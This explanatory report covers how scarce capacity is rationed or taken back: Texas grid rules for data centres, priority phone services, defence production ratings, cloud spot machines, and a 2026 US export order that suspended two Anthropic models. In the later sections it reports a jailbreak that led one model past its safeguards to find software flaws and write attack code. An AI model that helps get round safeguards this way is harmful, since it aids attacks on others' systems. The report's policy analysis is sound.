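Texas has since had to plan for a new kind of very large customer, the data centre. In October 2025, projects with a combined demand of 205 gigawatts were waiting to connect to its grid, and data centres made up 70% of that, according to *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas* (Brown, Gerbas and Irvin, 2025). The total was nearly three times the record winter demand at the time of the 2021 freeze, although developers will probably abandon many of the projects.

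Utilities normally plan as if every large customer will draw full power at the busiest moment of the year, and building enough lines and power stations for that can take years. A data centre that can switch off during the few busiest hours needs less of this equipment and could connect sooner. *Power Access for AI*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a bargain in which the customer gets a faster or larger connection in return for a mandatory plan to reduce its power use. Arushi Sharma Frank, who wrote it, also advises data centre developers, who would benefit from faster connections.

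Texas already did something similar for power stations. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, lets new stations connect quickly if they accept a higher risk that it will refuse their power when there is too much. Klass and Owen want to extend this to data centres through contracts and trading. They argue this would make utilities less likely to build power stations for data centres that never arrive, and put more of the risk on the companies that want the power.

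A Texas law of June 2025, Senate Bill 6, requires data centres and other large users that aren't critical to accept cuts when ERCOT orders blackouts, Utility Dive reported. The law also sets up a voluntary scheme through which users of 75 megawatts or more can reduce their demand or switch to backup generators when asked. Weil's *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Colocation Rules for Data Centers* notes that these measures can apply before an emergency as well as during one. In March 2026 the state's regulator published a draft rule on connecting new users of that size, which would make them disclose more about their plans and commit money in advance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

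The terms can be harsher than those of the Californian tariffs, under which PG&E's customers get a monthly payment for the risk of interruption. The law firm White & Case describes the regulator's conditions for connecting a data centre that shares a site with a wind farm in Texas. ERCOT must give the data centre at least 60 minutes' notice of a cut, but only "when practicable". The data centre gets its connection in return, but it can't join any programme that pays customers to reduce their use. Ensign, a company in the case, objected that this ban would deprive the grid of demand it could control in an emergency, but the regulator rejected the argument.

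Other arrangements depend more on negotiation. In 2025 Google agreed with Indiana Michigan Power to reduce or shift the electricity use of a planned $2 billion data centre campus when the grid is under stress. Google will also supply the utility with clean generating capacity.

A data centre with enough batteries or generators can obey an order to cut its use of grid electricity without its own customers noticing. Otherwise it has to delay computing work or move it elsewhere. An AI company could start with batch jobs whose results customers have agreed to receive within 24 hours, but a long emergency could still limit the supply of AI.

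Texas exempts critical users from the compulsory cuts, but a data centre that looks non-critical may run software for a hospital or a gas company. A regulator that classifies the building without asking about its customers could repeat the mistake of 2021. Western water disputes also show that rich users fight cuts they have agreed to, so Sharma Frank's proposal depends on equipment that lets the grid operator verify a reduction as it happens.

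Data centres can also harm the grid by disconnecting without being ordered to. They often have equipment that switches them to backup power when it detects a disturbance. If many do this at once, the grid suddenly has far more power than it needs, which can knock power stations offline. On 9 July 2026 the Texas regulator voted 5–0 for rules that require data centres and cryptocurrency mines to keep operating through disturbances (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). Technology companies say the rules could cost them billions of dollars.

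## How do telephone networks and cloud companies take capacity back?

Telephone and cloud companies can take capacity back more gently than a blackout, which stops whatever a customer is doing. Some of their capacity is always coming free as calls end and programs finish, so they can give the next free line to someone with priority, or warn a customer to save their work before taking a machine away. US law also lets the government put its own orders ahead of those a supplier has already accepted.

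### Priority phone calls in an emergency

After a hurricane or a bombing, more people try to phone than the network can connect. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs two services that help essential workers get through. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) covers landlines, and the Wireless Priority Service (WPS) covers mobile phones. In 2022 GETS had about 330,600 card holders and WPS about 606,000 users, according to the Federal Communications Commission's order *Review of Rules and Requirements for Priority Services* (2022).

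People qualify through their organisation's role. CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) lists governments at every level, plus companies and nonprofits that are essential to security, the economy or public health. It recommends that all firefighters and police officers enrol, whatever their rank, along with chief executives, repair technicians and media relations staff.

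WPS also sorts its users into five levels. The President, governors and mayors are in the first, police and hospital staff in the third, and power and water companies in the fourth. The first level also includes a few technicians who are essential to repairing the mobile networks. This is a sensible precaution, given that the lists of critical customers in Texas left out most of the gas sites that the power stations relied on. But phone networks need electricity too, and power company staff are three levels down. CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)* says that carriers use the levels only in extreme congestion. Otherwise, all WPS calls go ahead of ordinary ones.

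A GETS caller dials an access number and enters a PIN, which marks the call as priority. A WPS caller traditionally dials \*272 before the number. On internet-based phone networks, the call can carry a label that names the scheme and the level. Schulzrinne and Polk (2006), in *Communications Resource Priority for the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)*, specify that the equipment checks that the caller may use that level, then connects the call as usual if there is room. If there isn't, it either puts the call in a priority queue or ends a lower-priority call. Equipment that doesn't recognise the label normally treats the call as an ordinary one.

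A GETS call can wait in the queue for up to 30 seconds. It is also exempt from the limits that networks place on calls during congestion, and it can switch to another long-distance company if one is down. If the system that checks PINs breaks, GETS lets calls through anyway. That is reasonable for a service that rations scarce lines, because an impostor only takes a line from someone else for a few minutes. But an AI company that vets users because it fears an attack has good reason to refuse access when its vetting system breaks.

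### How often priority calls get through

CISA designed GETS to complete 90% of calls when demand is eight times the network's normal capacity. Results from real emergencies have been better than that:

| Emergency | Service | Calls completed |
|---|---|---|
| Superstorm Sandy, 2012 | GETS | Over 99% |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | WPS | 92% |
| Hurricane Michael, 2018 | GETS | 98.51% |
| Hurricane Michael, 2018 | WPS | 99.54% |

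*Priority Telecommunications Services for First Responders* (Chassin and Runfola, 2015) gives the figures for Sandy and Boston, and CISA's *DHS Priority Telecommunications Services Help Calls Go Through During Hurricane Season* (2019) gives those for Michael. The Michael percentages are less precise than they look because they cover only about 874 GETS calls, of which roughly 13 failed, and 438 WPS calls, of which roughly two failed.

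None of these figures comes with a completion rate for ordinary calls in the same place, so they don't show how much difference priority made. They also probably leave out failed attempts from phones with no working tower nearby, and a priority code can't help those phones. Michael damaged mobile networks in the Florida Panhandle so badly that the FCC investigated why repairs took so long.

People also have to know about WPS beforehand. When the Boston bombs went off, the operations director of a college ambulance service was with about 30 people, nearly all of them emergency responders. He told Chassin and Runfola that none of the others had heard of WPS. Officials rushed through 152 WPS applications during the Boston response and 317 activations after Hurricane Michael.

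### Waiting for a line or cutting someone off

CISA's public pages say that GETS and WPS calls don't cut off calls in progress. But the FCC's 2022 order lets mobile carriers interrupt or degrade other people's calls, data and video for WPS users at any of the five priority levels, without the consent of the people affected. The order doesn't let them do this to 911 calls. Carriers don't have to offer preemption, so whether a WPS call can displace someone else's depends on the carrier. T-Mobile's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)* advertises preemption as well as priority.

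Some military telephone networks have long allowed preemption, in which a higher-priority call ends a lower-priority one to take its capacity. The US Defense Switched Network labels calls by priority, from "routine" up to "flash-override". One call may displace several lower-priority calls if it needs more capacity. When the equipment preempts a call, it must send a reason so that the disconnected caller's phone can distinguish preemption from a fault.

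A queue is usually enough for telephones because, with many lines, one soon comes free. If 100 lines are all busy and calls last three minutes on average, a line comes free about every 1.8 seconds, so a caller at the front of the queue hardly notices the wait. With only five lines, one comes free every 36 seconds on average. If call lengths vary at random, a caller at the front would still be waiting after 30 seconds about 43% of the time.

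Cutting people off is therefore easiest to justify when there are few places or each user stays a long time. If 100 AI agents were each working on five-hour tasks, a place would come free only every three minutes on average. Cloud customers may keep a machine for weeks, so a cloud company that needs it back can't just wait for them to finish.

WPS users can also appeal decisions about their priority, a right that approved users of restricted AI models mostly lack. Under the current federal rule, *Wireless Priority Service (WPS) for National Security and Emergency Preparedness (NSEP)*, anyone whose priority the government refuses, changes or withdraws has 30 days to appeal to the Department of Homeland Security, and can then appeal to the FCC. Their service stays as it was until there is a decision. The rule also protects people without priority by requiring carriers to leave a reasonable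 amount of capacity for the public at all times.

### FirstNet keeps responders' priority switched on

FirstNet is a national broadband network for police, firefighters and other emergency workers, with its own core network that separates their traffic from everyone else's. Their priority is always on, so they don't have to dial a code, and it covers data as well as calls. Bratcher explains in *Experience FirstNet* that in severe congestion the network may move commercial users to other frequencies or briefly disconnect them. It can't take capacity from emergency workers to serve commercial users.

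Mobile networks can get congested even without a disaster. In Derry, New Hampshire, 3,300 students and their teachers all used the network when the high school let out, and police officers starting the evening shift sometimes couldn't connect for hours. Bratcher, the chief technology officer of the authority that oversees FirstNet, reports that the officers have stayed connected since they switched to FirstNet.

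The FCC decided in 2022 that its WPS rules don't govern priority inside FirstNet, which has its own legal basis. T-Mobile had objected because it wanted WPS users to get the same treatment on every network. Two hospital workers with the same role can therefore have different chances of getting through if only one has FirstNet.

### When the government's order goes first

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US government similar priority over a supplier's other customers. The government's purchasing rules, *Priorities and Allocations*, describe two ratings it can attach to an order. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both DO and unrated orders. Orders with the same rating rank equally.

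A supplier generally has to accept a rated order for something it already sells, and it can't charge more than it charges anyone else. It has to rearrange its schedule to deliver on time, and it passes the rating on to its own suppliers when it orders parts. But if the requested delivery date would make it late with an order it has already accepted at the same or a higher rating, it must refuse that date and offer a later one.

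Suppose a factory makes 100 radios a month and has promised all of them to ordinary customers. If a DO order for 30 arrives, those customers get only 70 that month. If a DX order for 80 follows, the DO buyer gets 20 and the ordinary customers get none. Their contracts still exist, but their radios will be late.

The Act protects the supplier from claims for damages caused by complying with a government order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. McDonnell Douglas relied on this protection after it delivered passenger jets late to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War, when military orders were taking scarce parts. Eastern won about $24.5 million at trial. A federal appeals court overturned the judgment in 1976 and held that the protection could cover delays caused by informal government requests as well as formal ratings.

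The other customers therefore bear much of the cost. A factory with an interruptible electricity contract receives a monthly payment for the risk, but Eastern had not agreed to that kind of risk and received no discount. BIS's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), issued by the Commerce Department bureau that runs the system, covers services and facilities as well as materials. In principle, a rated order for AI computing could delay a provider's other customers and leave them without a claim.

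Most of the Act's powers are temporary. They expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored them that November. As of August 2026, they were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The report also describes a bill that would allow the government to use ratings only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. At present the President can use them whenever he or she considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. The section that protects suppliers from damages does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

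### Renting a machine that the owner can take back

Cloud companies keep spare computers to cope with sudden demand. Rather than leave them idle, they rent them out cheaply on condition that they can take them back. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use the word "spot" for these machines:

| Company | Largest discount from the ordinary price | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 90% | 2 minutes |
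| Google | About 91% | 30 seconds |
| Microsoft | About 90% | 30 seconds |

The discount varies by machine type and location. The warning isn't guaranteed, so customers have to plan for losing a machine without one.

A cloud company takes machines back from spot customers mainly when customers who pay full price need them. Machines of different types or in different places aren't interchangeable, so a spot customer's risk depends on demand for that type of machine in that location. Amazon publishes approximate interruption rates for each type. Customers can reduce the risk of losing everything at once by spreading their work over several types and locations.

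Amazon doesn't disclose how it chooses which of two similar spot machines to take back. Google has said it tries not to take too many from one customer and prefers to take those that started most recently, because stopping them usually loses the least work. The vLLM server software also preempts the newest AI requests first.

Most people can't respond within two minutes, so the customer's software has to. The program checks for a warning every few seconds. When one arrives, it stops accepting new work and puts unfinished jobs back in a shared queue, where another machine can pick them up. It also copies any data it can't recreate to storage elsewhere, because the machine's disk may disappear with the machine. A program that copies one gigabyte per second can save at most 120 gigabytes in Amazon's two minutes but only 30 in Google's 30 seconds, so a customer who moves from Amazon to Google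 may have to redesign a program that worked before.

### Why Amazon gave up bidding

Amazon originally sold spot machines by auction, starting in 2009. Customers bid the most they would pay per hour, and everyone who got a machine paid the same market price. If the price rose above a customer's bid, they lost the machine. Suppose Amazon had three spare machines and four customers bid 50, 30, 20 and 10 cents. The first three would get machines at 20 cents each. If Amazon then needed one machine back, the price would rise to 30 cents and the customer who bid 20 would lose theirs.

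This is close to the spot market that Chao and Wilson used as their ideal for electricity, because the people who valued the machines most kept them. In practice, many customers bid far more than a machine's ordinary price to avoid interruptions, expecting to pay the low market price nearly all the time. When several of them did this for the same type of machine, the price could jump to several times the ordinary rate, and they had to pay it.

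It was also unclear how much the prices reflected demand. Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, computer scientists at the Technion in Israel, analysed Amazon's price history in 2011. They concluded that supply and demand usually didn't set the price, and that Amazon was probably using a hidden minimum price drawn at random from a narrow range. In such a system, the seller learns little from bids about who needs a machine most.

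Amazon dropped the auction in late 2017. Spot prices now move gradually with longer-term supply and demand, and customers pay the current price. They can still set a maximum, but a high maximum no longer protects them from losing the machine when Amazon needs it.

The change suggests that even technically skilled customers preferred a steady price to an auction they had to watch. The evidence is limited, because Amazon never published a comparison of the two systems and a simpler product also suited its own sales. A drawback of the new system is that urgent and trivial jobs on the same type of machine now face a similar risk of interruption. A customer with an urgent job can't pay a little more to lower that risk and has to pay full price for an ordinary machine instead. That leaves roughly two levels of reliability, though in the electricity example two were nearly as good as a full menu.

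### How often to save

A checkpoint is a saved state from which interrupted work can resume. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after an interruption. In 1974 John Young published a simple rule for the best interval between checkpoints.

Let *C* be the time it takes to save, *M* the average time between interruptions and *T* the time between saves. Saving takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the working time. An interruption comes halfway between two saves on average, so it destroys *T*/2 of work, and this happens once in every *M*. The total waste is:

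*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is smallest when they are equal, which gives Young's rule:

*T* = √(2*CM*)

If a save takes one minute and interruptions come every eight hours (480 minutes) on average, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 480), or about 31 minutes. Other intervals waste more:

| Time between saves | Time spent saving | Work repeated | Total waste (rounded) |
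|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20.0% | 0.5% | 20.5% |
| 10 minutes | 10.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| 31 minutes | 3.2% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| 1 hour | 1.7% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| 2 hours | 0.8% | 12.5% | 13.3% |

A rough estimate of *M* is good enough, since saving half as often as the rule recommends adds only about 1.5 percentage points.

Whether a spot machine saves money can depend on checkpoints. Suppose a job needs 24 hours on a spot machine with a 70% discount and the same random interruptions. If it saves a checkpoint every 31 minutes, it takes about 25.6 hours of machine time and costs as much as 7.7 hours at full price. Without checkpoints, it must run for 24 hours uninterrupted, which each attempt has only a 5% chance of doing. The expected machine time is then about 153 hours, which costs as much as 46 hours at full price, compared with 24 hours on an ordinary machine. These figures exclude the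 time needed to find and start a replacement.

A program can save less often if it gets enough warning before interruptions. A program that takes one minute to save can wait for Amazon's two-minute warning and lose almost nothing, but a 30-second warning is too short. If nine out of ten interruptions come with enough warning, regular saves are needed only for the rest, which occur every 80 hours on average. The best interval between regular saves then grows to about 98 minutes.

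### Which work can stand interruption

Spot machines suit work that divides into small, separate pieces. A film studio can render each frame of an animation on a different machine, and if the cloud company takes one machine back, another has to redo only that frame. Software tests and overnight document processing can be split up the same way. A website can also use spot machines if it has many interchangeable servers and stores customer data elsewhere.

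Long calculations can also tolerate interruptions if they save their progress regularly, but they lose more time when the machines depend on each other. Suppose 100 machines are each interrupted every eight hours on average, and each save takes one minute. If the machines do separate jobs, each job wastes about 6.5% of its time. If they are all training one AI model and losing any machine stops the rest, the job is interrupted every 4.8 minutes on average. It would then take about twice as long as it would without interruptions, even if every replacement machine started instantly.

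Live phone calls and emergency dispatch systems are poorly suited to capacity that can be taken back, because users notice a gap of even a few seconds. A database that holds the only copy of recent sales is also poorly suited. A checkpoint can't undo what a program has already done in other systems. If the program charged a customer's card after its last save, it may charge the card again when it repeats that step. An AI agent can send the same email twice for the same reason.

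## Who can withdraw access, and what happened when they did?

People who pay full price for an AI model agree, under the provider's terms of service, that their access may be interrupted suddenly. Cloud companies' spot customers accept the same risk in return for a large discount. A government can also order a provider to withdraw a model. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to cut off every user of its two newest models.

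### What the terms of service allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve the right to suspend or close an individual's account. Their consumer terms, as they stood in 2025, gave similar grounds but promised different amounts of warning:

| Provider | Grounds | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breaking its rules, a legal requirement, or a risk of harm to OpenAI or anyone else | Promised only before closing inactive free accounts | To its support team |
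| Anthropic | A belief that the user has broken its terms, or a legal requirement | None required | Through an online form |
| Google | Serious or repeated breaches, a legal requirement, or conduct that harms Google or others | When reasonably possible, with the reason and a chance to respond | To Google |

Google could skip the warning if giving one might cause harm, break the law or compromise an investigation.

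Suspending an attacker immediately makes sense, because an attacker would use a week's notice to complete the attack. But an honest user whom the provider mistakes for an attacker also loses access without warning, and has to appeal to that same provider. Anthropic announces model retirements in advance, so its customers have had more protection against losing an old model than against losing their whole account.

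### Three customers that lost service

Windsurf makes a coding assistant and sold its users access to Claude. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, although Windsurf wanted to keep paying for it. OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf at the time, according to press reports. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for long-term customers.

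Windsurf's sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought Windsurf and announced that Windsurf's users had full access to Claude again. The timing suggests that rivalry mattered more than scarcity, though Anthropic may also have had more chips by then. Besanson's model showed only that a supplier can have a motive to treat its rivals badly, but in this case an executive openly gave a rival's involvement as a reason for withdrawing access.

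Anthropic next restricted access based on who owned the customer. It already refused to serve China, but some Chinese companies reached Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 5 September 2025 it barred companies controlled from countries it doesn't serve, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based there. A software company in Singapore with a Chinese parent could therefore lose access even if its work was harmless. Anthropic argued that the law in those countries could force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

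On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense because of how the unit was using them. In August the Guardian had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company acted after a review found evidence supporting parts of the report.

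Microsoft used its own business records for that review and did not read the customer's files. This protects customers' privacy, but a provider may not notice a serious breach until an outsider reveals it. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the newspaper's first article, so the cut-off probably didn't destroy them.

No government ordered any of these cutoffs. Customers who lost access could look for another supplier, and Windsurf offered its users Google's Gemini at a discount.

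### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that gave the US government a part in deciding who gets new models first. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to design a voluntary system within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to determine which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to these models and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get them early.

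The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to other trusted partners. Several news reports describe this as 30 days before public release, but the partners' early access comes in between, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order also says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different legal power to require a licence for two such models.

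### How an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. It had tested Fable with the government beforehand. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main demand, quoted in a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026), was that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever they were. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

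A foreign person here means someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered a French engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco, even if she worked for Anthropic. It also covered every destination abroad, so it applied to supplying the models to an American in Paris.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An email address, payment card or location doesn't prove citizenship. API requests are even harder to check, because one American company's software may pass on questions from employees in a dozen countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned business customers that the restriction could also cover their own tools and agents if foreign staff used the models through them.

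Even a good check for foreign users would have left a large legal risk. If a model had 200 million users, half of them foreign, a check that blocked 99% of the foreign users would still leave a million with access, and each might count as a violation. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

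Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Other accounts put more weight on a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The jailbreak made Fable identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case Fable also wrote code to demonstrate an attack.

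David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the administration's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. By his account, a trusted partner showed the jailbreak to officials, who asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, so the government used export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the flaw made a "cyber weapon" operable.

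Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

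Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond what other public models already posed. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that he told reporters almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action.

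Stamos worked for an AI security company, and security firms had their own reasons to want the models back. But Anthropic's later tests support his conclusion, since a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, reproduced the same attack code. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The published evidence therefore suggests that this jailbreak was minor, but it doesn't show how alarming the first report looked to officials who had to decide quickly.

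The government's response also didn't match either danger very well. It barred foreigners, though an American criminal could use a jailbreak too. It then lifted the ban after Anthropic had trained a better classifier and promised closer cooperation, but fixing a jailbreak doesn't stop a foreign army from using the model for work that its safeguards allow. This sequence fits Sacks's account, in which the ban was a way to make Anthropic act, better than it fits the fear of diversion in Lutnick's letter.

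Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, who headed the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the export controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Two weeks later OpenAI limited a release at the administration's request, which is some evidence that the administration's concern went beyond one company, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

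### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This one covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth that Just Security called unprecedented.

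Export law can apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law may treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. It is unclear whether someone who types a question into Fable has received any technology, because the weights stay on the provider's computers and the user sees only an answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that this counts as a release:

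- In 2016 Commerce explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.
- Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.
- The rule on deemed exports covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to source code, and it is still excluded.

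The last point weakens the best reply Commerce could make, that giving a foreign laboratory access to a model amounts to handing over the technology because the laboratory might copy the model through distillation. If laborious copying doesn't turn object code into a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should turn access to a model into one.

Another argument is that each answer is an export, since instructions for a cyberattack might be controlled information even if the model isn't. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. But while it would be a reason to control dangerous answers, it could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute.

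The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, so it is an odd basis for refusing civilians in Canada. He also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called the directive's backing novel and uncertain. Both identified remote access as a weak point. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover remote use.

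One customer, the American legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a ruling. Members of Congress had also questioned the directive in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) describes the directive as a significant new use of export controls with consequences for the whole American AI industry.

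### Access returns in two stages

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He listed them in an annex to his letter and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

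The new permission covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations, so a person's access to Mythos now depended more on their employer than their nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from a copy of the letter that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". An approved organisation could therefore lose access again without warning.

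Partners abroad had to wait for access. Semafor reported that American officials were worried about Anthropic's earlier choice of partners, which reportedly included a South Korean telephone company that the officials thought had links to China. European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Some web pages wrongly give 18 June as the date of Fable's return, perhaps because of confusion with the length of the shutdown, which Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* put at 18 days. Until 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable. After that, they had to pay for it with usage credits.

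Anthropic made several promises as part of the settlement. It would give the government earlier access to important new models and to their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government tests. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks, so that companies and governments could agree on when one is serious. The draft scores four things:

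1. How much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools
2. How many kinds of attack it helps with
3. How little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
4. How easily other people can find it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on the third, since the user only had to ask Fable to look through some code. A scale like this would have given the two sides something more specific to argue about than whether Fable was a cyber weapon. But it wouldn't bind the government, and the companies drafting it have an interest in keeping their models on sale.

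### OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers

On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers at the government's request. The company judged that the main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking, and that it didn't cross OpenAI's own threshold for the most serious cyber risk. It had still shown the government the models beforehand.

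Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026), OpenAI describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, the administration approved them. OpenAI's wording could mean that it shared the list either to inform the government or to get its permission.

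OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of its ordinary models. The delay did much less damage than the Fable shutdown because nobody outside the preview had built anything on the new model. A government that doubts a model's safety can therefore do users much less harm by objecting before the release.

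John Coleman, a lawyer at the free speech group FIRE, objected to both interventions. He warned of a future in which a few people control a powerful means of expression without democratic accountability.

### A list that nobody outside can check

In mid-July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the Trump administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the most advanced models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a reprint of the CNBC report). A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval, while the White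 House called participation voluntary.

Both descriptions could be accurate. No law required OpenAI to submit a list, but the government had just shut down a competitor's two best models within hours, which may have made a voluntary request hard to refuse. Anthropic is open about the government's role. Under its current rules, it reviews new applicants for its Specialized Access tier together with officials.

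The administration finished its framework around the 1 August deadline and met technology companies on 4 August to discuss it. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed this but gave no details of the contents. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

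The White House's AI vetting plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to the headline of a 5 August news report (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). If that is right, the plan leaves out some of the models that are hardest for a government to recall once their developers have published the weights. The reason may be that cheaper models are usually weaker.

CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then, groups on the left and right had joined in asking the White House to release it. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules, while the administration had left most open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the tests can prepare for them during training, while a smaller rival may not learn what it needed to do until it has built the model.

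Companies that only want to use the models had a similar problem. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported widespread confusion about the trusted partner programme and described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. The executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help with access to these models where appropriate. It sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, no deadline for a decision and no appeal procedure, and it expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

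Keeping the NSA's tests secret has some justification, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them. Secret membership conditions are much harder to justify. The government already publishes criteria for priority telephone service and allows appeals. A bank that knew why it was rejected as a trusted partner could correct a mistake or improve its security.

### What changed by December 2026

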